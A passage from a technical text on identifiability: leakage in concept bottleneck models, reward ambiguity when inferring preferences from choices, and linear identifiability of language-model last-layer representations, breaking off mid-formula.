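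### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage in the bird example, because both outputs round to the right answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the class $y$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

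Here $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. For the two black-winged species, the predicted concept determines the class even though the true concept contains no information about it, so the score is 1, its maximum. A second score measures the extra information that predicted concepts contain about one another.

To measure the damage to interventions, they also trained a separate head on the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of the original model when given all the true concepts. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the original model's accuracy was.

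| Data and model | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) | Intervention shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, probabilities, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic table, logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| dSprites, logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| dSprites, logits, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| Shapes3D, probabilities, $\lambda=0.1$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
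| Shapes3D, probabilities, $\lambda=0.01$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

The two models in each pair perform almost the same on the usual tests, but only one responds correctly to true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful warning but can't replace trying interventions.

A model can also score low simply because it does not predict the class from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's score is almost zero because it predicts the class from the image.

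### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage would do little to improve class predictions if every feature that separates the classes were labelled. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect of a missing label on data generated from three independent numbers. The class was positive whenever at least two of the numbers were positive, but only the signs of the first two were labelled. Those signs decide the class when they agree, and the third sign decides it in the other half of cases. A network that received the two true signs predicted the class with an AUC of 0.875, while a joint bottleneck with just two outputs reached 0.999. Each output also predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, which shows that the unlabelled concept had leaked into the labelled ones.

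Mahinpei and colleagues added a free output to capture whatever the labels miss, but it didn't reliably learn the third sign. Its AUC for that sign averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. Some of this spread may come only from runs in which the output's scale was reversed, since an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1. But the free output sometimes contained information about the labelled signs too.

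The labels don't require the free output to represent the unlabelled concept on its own. Write the three signs as bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose the free output records whether $c$ differs from $a$. The head can recover $c$ by comparing the free output with $a$, so it makes the same predictions as if the free output were $c$. This is the same problem as a size dial that sets the right size but also changes the colour. Requiring the free output to be independent of the labelled concepts doesn't help, because if $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing $a$ reveals nothing about whether the two differ.

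The mixture spoils interventions even if the labelled outputs are otherwise clean. Let the true bits be $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=1$, so the class is positive. Suppose the encoder wrongly predicts $a=0$ and therefore sets the free output to "different", meaning that $c$ differs from $a$. The head infers $c=1$, counts one positive sign and gives the wrong class. When a person corrects $a$ to 1, the free output is still "different", so the head infers $c=0$, again counts one positive sign and gives the same wrong class.

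Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to repair this by updating the free outputs whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model treats concepts and free outputs as jointly Gaussian and learns the covariances between them. For one concept with predicted mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, correcting it to $c$ shifts the mean of a free output by

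$$\frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(c-\mu_c),$$

where $\sigma_{rc}$ is their covariance. Marcou and colleagues report better predictions than competing models on several incomplete sets of concepts, with interventions that still work. The method encourages consistent corrections but doesn't guarantee that a free output represents a single missing concept. In the example with three bits, the free output rises with $a$ when $c=0$ and falls with $a$ when $c=1$, so a single covariance for all inputs would be zero.

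### What it costs to prevent leakage

The simplest defence is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. Both 0.99 and 0.90 become 1, so the information about eye colour is lost. If the rounded concepts always match their labels, they can't carry any information beyond those labels. Parisini and colleagues found that the leakage scores of such *hard* models did not differ significantly from zero. A softer version draws many sets of binary concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the head's predictions; *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) includes it in its comparison. With this version, eye colour in the bird example could change the average probability of a species by at most nine percentage points.

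The loss of accuracy from preventing leakage depends on how much the concepts leave out. Without leakage, the two black-winged species are indistinguishable again, and accuracy returns to 50 per cent. In the experiment with three signs, the AUC falls from 0.999 to 0.875. On the bird photographs, independent training, in which the head never learns from the encoder's outputs, gave an error rate about four percentage points higher than joint training. A joint model that used probabilities instead of logits misclassified 22.4 per cent of the birds, compared with 19.9 per cent with logits, but responded better to interventions. On the X-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network. Radiologists use the ten labelled concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters.

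Penalties on leakage have the same limit. The most common approach is to raise $\lambda$, and Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero. This helped less when the head took logits as input, as the small weights in the table would suggest. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, models often learned the class poorly or leaked more. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend penalising mutual information between the outputs if the concepts are independent, though they acknowledge that an output could still mix several concepts. Even a perfect penalty would remove whatever accuracy the leakage had provided, and only a label for eye colour would restore that accuracy without leakage.

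Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that lists of concepts are rarely complete, because people can't foresee every useful concept and annotation is expensive. Automatically generated concepts haven't solved this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. On the bird data, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the list of concepts became shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes keeping leakage that helps prediction, provided that training also minimises the class loss with every concept set to its true value.

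*Concept embedding models* show how this can work. For each concept they compute two vectors from the picture, $\hat c^+$ for "present" and $\hat c^-$ for "absent", and pass the head the mixture

$$\hat p\,\hat c^+ + (1-\hat p)\,\hat c^-,$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of the concept. Setting $\hat p$ to 1 selects $\hat c^+$, but that vector can still record the eye colour. The birdwatcher can now correct the wings without erasing the eyes. For these models, good responses to interventions are therefore no evidence that leakage is absent.

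The remaining problem is that the explanation is incomplete. The model displays "black wings" but uses eye colour, which it does not display, to choose between the species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but a hard model's prediction follows entirely from the concepts it displays, even when the prediction is wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that controlled leakage about the class can be useful when concepts are missing, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

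### Learning the rule with few concept labels

Some models learn both the concepts and the rule from class labels alone. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the theory of shortcuts under fixed rules to this case. As before, $\alpha$ maps true concepts to learned ones, but $\beta$ is now the learned rule and $\beta^*$ the true one. A pair fits perfectly if

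$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

The pair has the intended meaning if the learned concepts match the true ones, apart from their order and a one-to-one renaming of each concept's values, and the learned rule reverses those changes. Any other pair that fits perfectly is a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of perfectly fitting pairs minus the number with the intended meaning.

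For example, suppose one network reads both digits in a pair of handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Each pair is labelled by whether its sum is odd, and the data include every possible pair. If the rule from digits to label is fixed, the network must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit, which leaves 32 ways to read the digits. If the rule is learned, the network only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same reading. This leaves 84 ways, of which 24 keep all four digits distinct and 60 merge digits of the same parity.

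The rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of readings. If the network merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, it uses only four entries, and the other twelve can contain anything. Counting every possible table gives 55,320 combinations of network and table that fit perfectly. Bortolotti and colleagues report about 111,000 joint shortcuts, or about 127 if they ignore differences in unused entries, and 63 under the fixed rule. These figures match the calculation if the model may also swap the two pictures, which doubles the number of solutions. They describe the range as 0 to 4, but the figures fit four digits. The large total therefore mostly reflects what the model would do with readings it never produces, and only a small part reflects different concepts.

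Labels for some of the digits reduce the ambiguity but may not remove it:

| Digits with labels | Ways to read the digits |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| 0 | 21 |
| 0 and 1 | 7 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2 |
| All four | 1 |

With labels for 0, 1 and 2, the network can still read every 3 as a 1, because both are odd.

Bortolotti and colleagues extend their theorem about mixed shortcuts to learned rules, proving that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. They make the same assumptions as for fixed rules, including the one about hedging. An ordinary linear head satisfies that assumption only under further conditions, such as having weights that make its answers nearly certain.

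Adding two digits meets the condition on shortcuts when the data contain every pair and one network reads both digits, because pairs of identical digits again rule out any confusion. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model without concept labels, then matched its readings to the digits' names. It identified the digits with an F1 score of 0.99 (out of 1). Without an entropy term, the score fell to 0.74 although 98 per cent of the sums were still correct, so identifiability didn't ensure that training found the right concepts.

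When the label was only the parity of the sum, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the class and 0.09 on the digits. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 0.99 and 0.43. Concept labels helped, but combining them with reconstruction, an entropy term or contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the rule any further. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar readings for altered copies of a picture, did stop the network from merging digits. Training the head on examples of the correct rule was no more effective, because parity allows shortcuts even under the correct rule.

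In the last experiment, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model could then fit the data perfectly by calling the sum odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even. This simple rule is wrong for every missing pair, and models trained without concept labels scored 0.01 on those pairs. Labelling every digit raised the score only to 0.40, because the head still had no examples of the missing combination. With labels for every digit and direct training on the correct rule, the score reached 0.97.

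## Preferences inferred from observed choices

A bottleneck model that learns both its concepts and its rule from class labels can offset a wrong concept with a wrong rule. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour faces the same problem, because they can record what a person chose but not what the person wanted or how those wants led to the choice.

Suppose a café sells one hot drink and one cold drink, and a regular customer buys the cold one 73 per cent of the time. Economists often describe such choices with a *logit* model:

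$$P(\text{cold}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u_{\text{cold}}-u_{\text{hot}})}}.$$

Here $u$ is the utility of each drink, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the customer picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very large values she almost never errs. A utility gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ gives a 73 per cent chance that she picks the better drink, but so does a gap of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$. Only the product of the gap and $\beta$ is identifiable. The customer may have a mild preference that she follows fairly consistently, or a strong one that she often fails to follow. Someone ordering for her would choose the cold drink either way, but someone deciding which of two customers should get the last cold drink would want to know the gap.

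A price change can distinguish the two cases. Suppose utility is measured in dollars and the café raises the price of the cold drink by a dollar. If the gap was 1, it falls to 0 and the customer buys the cold drink half the time, whereas if it was 10, it falls to 9 and she still buys it 71 per cent of the time. This works if every dollar matters equally to her and the price doesn't change how carefully she chooses.

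Choices can look random even when people make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually assume people always pick their best option, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. If the unseen part of each option's utility follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, the result is the same logit formula. The 73 per cent could therefore describe a customer who sometimes chooses wrongly, or one who always chooses the best option but is thirstier on some days than on others.

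### Planners and rewards

The logit model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about preferences from behaviour without any such assumption. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and wants to recover the reward function.

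"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy. There is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

Sam says he wants to be asleep by eleven but watches television until one. Most people would conclude that he values sleep and has poor self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other planner–reward pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly, and the table applies them to Sam.

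| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what Sam does | Zero for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Keep the television on |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Stop Sam from doing whatever he would have done, including eating breakfast |

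All three predict Sam's behaviour as well as the ordinary explanation does, and they differ only when somebody acts on the reward. Choosing a cautious policy doesn't protect an assistant either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. For every policy, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

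### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists who have several explanations for the same data often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose we have the shortest program that produces a planner–reward pair that fits Sam. We can add a few lines that run the planner on the reward to get Sam's policy, and a few more that turn that policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Each of these pairs therefore needs a program at most a few lines longer than the shortest one.

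For any planner $p$ and reward function $R$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then the pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ and is only slightly longer to describe, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish a person who wants sleep from one who wants to avoid it.

These results show that the strange pairs are nearly the simplest, but not that the ordinary explanation is less simple. Armstrong and Mindermann support that second claim with arguments and a conjecture. The ordinary explanation has to specify how far a person's behaviour falls short of their goals in every situation, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify that bias and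 hundreds of others. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and people sometimes revise their own, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle which judgements are right.

One reply is that a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available. Sam's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by computing what he wants and how he plans. The strange pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few extra lines, so the ordinary explanation would be simpler. The argument also seems to prove too much. In physics, a single law listing everything that ever happens wouldn't be much longer than the shortest theory that implies the same list, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

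The reply shows that the conjecture is unproved, but it would give the ordinary explanation an advantage of only a few lines, and the size of that advantage depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some contrived languages would make the ordinary explanation the shortest. The shortest program for Sam's behaviour also might not divide into a goal and a planner. The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists can test rival laws with new experiments, while all the pairs here predict the same behaviour from Sam in any experiment.

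Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Asking Sam what he wants is sensible, but his answer is also behaviour, and somebody must decide how far to trust it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

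### Rewards behind a sequence of choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* usually avoids this problem by assuming a planner. A person moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each, and weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is less than 1. The observer knows $\gamma$ and the probability that each action leads to each state. The usual planner follows the logit formula, with each action's total expected future reward in place of its immediate utility. Even when the observer also knows how noisy the planner is, a large ambiguity remains.

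For example, suppose that people may join or leave a firm once a year, and that the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose also that two accounts of their preferences are the same, except that the second adds a reward of 9 for joining, subtracts 1 for each year of staying, and subtracts 10 for leaving. Under the second account, someone who joins and stays forever gains an extra 9 and then loses $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. Someone who leaves after a year gains 9 and loses $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The changes cancel whatever the person does, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether people enjoy joining the firm or working there.

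This is an example of *potential shaping*, which changes a reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The function $\Phi$ can give each state any value. In the example it is 10 at the firm and 0 elsewhere.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much freedom this leaves. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining $n$ numbers can be any function $v$ that gives the total future value of being in each state. For each choice of $v$, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy $\pi$:

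$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability and $\lambda = 1/\beta$ is the amount of noise. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved in 2002 that essentially only a function of the state remains undetermined.

Other kinds of data leave different ambiguities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer could learn from unlimited data of each kind. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. The noisy cases assume that the observer knows $\beta$.

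| Data | What stays free in the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices of actions | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Preferences between gambles on trajectories | The same, plus the overall scale |
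| Noisy comparisons of all fragments of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible events |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A person who always picks the better of two fragments reveals only their order. If she picks it 73 per cent of the time in one comparison and 95 per cent in another, and $\beta$ is 1, the gaps in value are about 1 and 3. As with the café customer, calculating these gaps requires knowing $\beta$.

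The remaining ambiguity in the reward may be harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these sources are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data was collected. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Such a system needs to rank routes on familiar roads, so it doesn't have to distinguish between rewards that rank them identically.

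Changing the environment is riskier. Suppose the café sells mystery cans that are equally likely to contain lemonade or cola. Rewards of 4 for lemonade and −2 for cola average 1, as do rewards of 1 for each, so we can't tell them apart from purchases. If the café changes the mix to nine lemonades for every cola, the averages become 3.4 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds of an action's outcomes change, its average reward under the new odds could be any value.

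The customer may also be mistaken about the odds. She might buy the can because she thinks it always contains lemonade. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats an agent's beliefs about the world as only partly identifiable from behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible when conditions change.

### Two people with different patience

Observing a second person can remove the shaping ambiguity. Suppose someone less patient, with $\gamma = 0.5$, faces the same rewards at the firm. For her, the extra 9 for joining far exceeds the later losses, which add up to only $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$ if she stays. The change that had no effect on the patient person makes joining much more attractive to her, so comparing their choices shows whether the change is present.

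Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or different transition probabilities, $T$ and $\tilde T$. Suppose that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Then at most one reward function fits both people's behaviour, up to adding a constant. The condition rules out any shaping that could escape notice in both sets of choices. It is more likely to hold when actions have varied effects on what happens next. In the example of the firm, any two different discount factors are enough.

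The theorem also requires both people to use the logit planner and the observer to know $\lambda$, both discount factors and all the transition probabilities. If the two people share an unknown $\lambda$, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. The reward must depend only on the state and action, so a mystery can whose contents have changed doesn't count as the same reward. The two people must also differ enough for the difference to be detectable in the data. At the firm, solving for the value of being employed there involves dividing by $\gamma - \tilde\gamma$. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this multiplies errors in the estimated choice probabilities by a hundred.

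An observer can sometimes learn as much about the reward from one person's choices as from two people's. If the reward is the same every year and the person knows which year will be their last, their choices change as that year approaches. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this change identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows what the person receives at the end.

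But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that choices can't reveal a reward that depends only on variables people can't influence, such as the weather. If a customer enjoys warm days, this adds the same amount to the value of every drink. It doesn't affect which drink they choose, so the café can't infer it from purchases, however many customers it observes.

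### When the best fit is wrong

The theorems assume that people choose as the model describes. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives an example of what can happen when they don't. An analyst infers customers' utilities from the drinks they buy. Customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature.

Suppose that three quarters of days are warm, and our regular customer buys the cold drink on 95 per cent of warm days and 7 per cent of cool ones, or 73 per cent of days overall. An analyst who fixes $\beta$ at 1 will infer a utility gap of 1 in favour of the cold drink, but the gap is about 2.9 on warm days and −2.6 on cool ones. Steinhardt describes moving the utilities closer together as one way to fit variation that a model can't explain. The model's predictions are correct on average, but the customer never has the mild preference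 that the analyst inferred.

If another recorded variable follows the temperature, the model may attribute the temperature's effect to that variable. Suppose the owner puts out parasols only on warm days. A model that includes parasols will predict purchases well, and will infer that parasols raise the utility of a cold drink by about 5.5. If the owner then puts out parasols on a cool day to sell more cold drinks, the model will predict a 95 per cent probability that the customer buys one, but the true probability is 7 per cent.

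This failure differs from the one with $\beta$ and the utility gap, where many values fit equally well and one of them could be right. Here, once the analyst has fixed $\beta$, exactly one gap fits best, and it is wrong on every day. More purchases of the same kind solve neither problem, and in the second they make the analyst more confident in the wrong gap, much as unlabelled data did for mixture models with false assumptions. Adding an assumption can solve the first problem, but a false one causes the second.

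A good fit doesn't rule out the second failure. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. A model is *statistically* misspecified if it can't match the distribution of the data, and *econometrically* misspecified if it gets the relation between the data and the quantity of interest wrong. A model can be econometrically misspecified without being statistically misspecified. The analyst's model matches the café's sales exactly, so no test of fit on those sales would reject it.

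### Judging a utility by its predictions elsewhere

Steinhardt points out that calling a variable "utility" doesn't make it the customer's utility, and that her preferences may not follow a utility function. He proposes judging an inferred variable by whether it leads to good predictions in a wide range of counterfactual settings, meaning ones that could have occurred but didn't.

Both café models fail this test. In a colder town where only a quarter of days are warm, the customer would buy the cold drink 29 per cent of the time, but the first model predicts 73 per cent. The second model fails when parasols appear on a cool day. A model that includes temperature passes both tests, and its utilities are correct if the analyst has the right $\beta$.

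Steinhardt claims only that an aspect of utility must match reality if it would affect someone's action in one of the settings considered. A gap of 1 and a gap of 10 both pass or both fail the test until a setting changes the price. The customer's enjoyment of warm weather never affects her choice of drink, so the test can't check it. It also can't tell Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs apart, because they all imply the same behaviour for Sam in every setting.

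Andrews and colleagues give a reason to favour this kind of test. If a preference parameter has meaning only within one model, it makes little sense to ask for its true value when that model is false. But the question of what people would buy at a different price has an answer even if the model is wrong.

One of several commenters who objected to Steinhardt's post wrote that counterfactuals don't solve misspecification, because predicting a counterfactual also requires a correct model. Steinhardt partly concedes this in the post, saying that it is unclear how to train a model for settings nobody has observed. Economists often face this difficulty. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used inferred preferences to predict the effects of lowering Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so there was little historical data to check the predictions against.

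The same commenter warned against treating every stable correlation as causal. Siblings' eye colours are correlated almost everywhere, but one sibling's eye colour doesn't cause the other's. The settings in the test must therefore include interventions, such as putting out parasols on a cool day. Steinhardt does ask for these when the question is causal.

Another commenter blamed failures of inference on the data instead of the model, arguing that there are either too few data or plenty that aren't rich enough, and that the latter happens only when the model is misspecified. The café example partly supports this, since recording the temperature would solve the problem. But the last claim is wrong, because even if the logit model is exactly right, unlimited sales at one price can't separate $\beta$ from the utility gap. Steinhardt states that a correct model recovers the true parameters under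 unspecified technical conditions, and identifiability has to be one of them.

A third objection was that a sufficiently capable learner would not keep using a bad model. It would notice that a straight line doesn't fit a curve and try other shapes until one fit. This works when the misfit is visible, but the learner would see no misfit in the café's sales. It would have to suspect that something outside the data matters, and then look up the weather or ask the owner to move the parasols.

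## Language models that make the same predictions

Two language models can make the same predictions, and researchers would like to know whether their internal representations then match too. They might not, just as the café's sales model could match every sale and still be wrong about the customer. A language model learns from text in which each *token*, a word or part of a word, is the label for what comes before it. Nobody labels topic, grammar or tone, so these are latent. But a language model has far more possible labels than most classifiers, often tens of thousands, and with so many, the predictions can determine the last layer's representations up to a linear map.

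### Identical predictions

Most language models end in the same way. After reading a text $x$, the model has a vector $f(x)$ of $m$ activations in its last layer. It also stores a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$, and gives that token the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models make the same predictions and their token vectors vary enough, their last layers differ only by a linear map. Let the second model have vectors $f'$ and $g'$. Dividing the probability of $y$ by that of some fixed token $y_0$ cancels the sums, and taking logarithms gives

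$$(g(y) - g(y_0))^\top f(x) = (g'(y) - g'(y_0))^\top f'(x).$$

Now choose $m$ tokens besides $y_0$. Make the first model's differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$, and the second model's differences the columns of $L'$. The $m$ equations become

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = (L' L^{-1})^\top f'(x).$$

The last step requires $L$ to be invertible. This is what "vary enough" means, and Roeder and colleagues call it the *diversity condition*. It requires at least $m+1$ tokens, which a large vocabulary easily provides. If the vectors $f(x)$ also span all $m$ dimensions, the map between the models is invertible.

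Reizinger and colleagues used the same subtraction to relate a classifier to the true latent variables. Here it relates two models to each other, so the proof requires no assumption about how people produce text, but it establishes only statistical identifiability.

Suppose two models with two activations each complete the sentence "The soup is too …" and similar ones with "hot", "cold" or "salty". The first model's token vectors are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so its activations $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the log odds of "cold" and "salty" against "hot". The second model's token vectors are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so to make the same predictions it must have activations $(f_1,\, f_2 - f_1)$. If two texts have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the first model, they are at right angles there, but in the second model their activations are $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, at an angle of 135 degrees.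 Researchers often use these angles to judge whether a model treats two texts as similar, but the angles can differ between models that make the same predictions.

The equations also limit what the last layer can contain. Since $L^\top f(x)$ is a list of $m$ log odds, $f(x)$ is a linear recoding of those log odds. A probe that reads the writer's profession from this layer must therefore be using the profession's effect on the next token. The smile classifier could store a coordinate for glasses that doesn't affect its output, but a model that meets the diversity condition can't store such a coordinate in its last layer. Earlier layers may still hold information that doesn't affect the prediction.

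### Models of different width

The proof assumes that both models have the same number of activations. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and the diversity condition. The second soup model could then have a third activation $q(x)$, which can be any function of the text, and all three token vectors could have the same third entry. Only differences between token vectors affect the probabilities, so the predictions stay the same whatever $q$ is.

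Marconato and colleagues therefore separate the part of each vector that affects the predictions, the effective part, from the rest. Roughly, a direction belongs to the effective part if some texts have a component along it and the token vectors differ along it. The number of independent directions in this part is the model's *effective complexity*, which is 2 for the soup models with two activations and for the one with three. They prove that two models, whatever their widths, make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and their effective parts are related by invertible linear maps that preserve the log odds.

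This explains when a pattern found in one model must also appear in another. Researchers have often noticed, for instance, that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the two differences are parallel within the effective part if and only if there is a non-zero constant $\beta$ such that, for every text $s$,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \,\log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}.$$

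The equation involves only predictions, so it holds either in every model with those predictions or in none. Outside the effective part, the same two differences may be parallel in one of these models but not in another. The equation must hold even after texts in which "easiest" fits and "luckiest" makes no sense, so in real models it is probably approximate at best.

Some linear probes carry over in the same way. Suppose that after any text $s$, someone appends the question "Is the text written in English?" and records the model's log odds of "yes" against "no". It may be possible to calculate these log odds from the activations before the question, as $w^\top f(s) + b$. If a second model makes the same predictions and $f(s) = A f'(s)$, then

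$$w^\top f(s) + b = (A^\top w)^\top f'(s) + b,$$

so a linear probe with weights $A^\top w$ works on the second model. This fails if the probe uses a direction outside the effective part. The probe also only anticipates the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

The theorem compares only models with the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues also point out that a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, although some sequences may never occur in real text. If so, the models are misspecified, and no amount of training will make them match the true distribution exactly.

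Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared the resulting vectors using *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors agree best and averages the resulting correlations. The average is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other. For every pair of models, they compared the last layer and three earlier ones, and the last layers were the most similar. In separate experiments with image patches, similarity rose with more training, more data and wider networks. The four versions of GPT-2 don't make identical predictions, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why their last layers were so similar.

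### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so we need to know what follows from approximate agreement. The usual measure of disagreement between distributions $p$ and $q$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over tokens drawn from $p$. Training reduces this divergence, because if text has the distribution $p$, a model's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum by exactly its KL divergence from $p$.

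*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map brings their representations close together. This can happen because unlikely tokens contribute little to the divergence. Suppose one model gives "accordion" a probability of one in a million after "The soup is too", and another gives it one in a trillion. This adds only about 0.000013 nats to the divergence, but the log odds differ by nearly 14. The last layer encodes log odds, so its geometry can change a great deal while the loss barely changes. Tightly clustered classes caused the same difficulty in Reizinger and colleagues' simulations.

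Nielsen and colleagues instead measure the distance between logits, the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the softmax. Let $u(x)$ be the list of all the logits for a text, shifted so that they add up to zero. The squared *logit distance* between two models is

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2.$$

They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the two last layers is at least

$$1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

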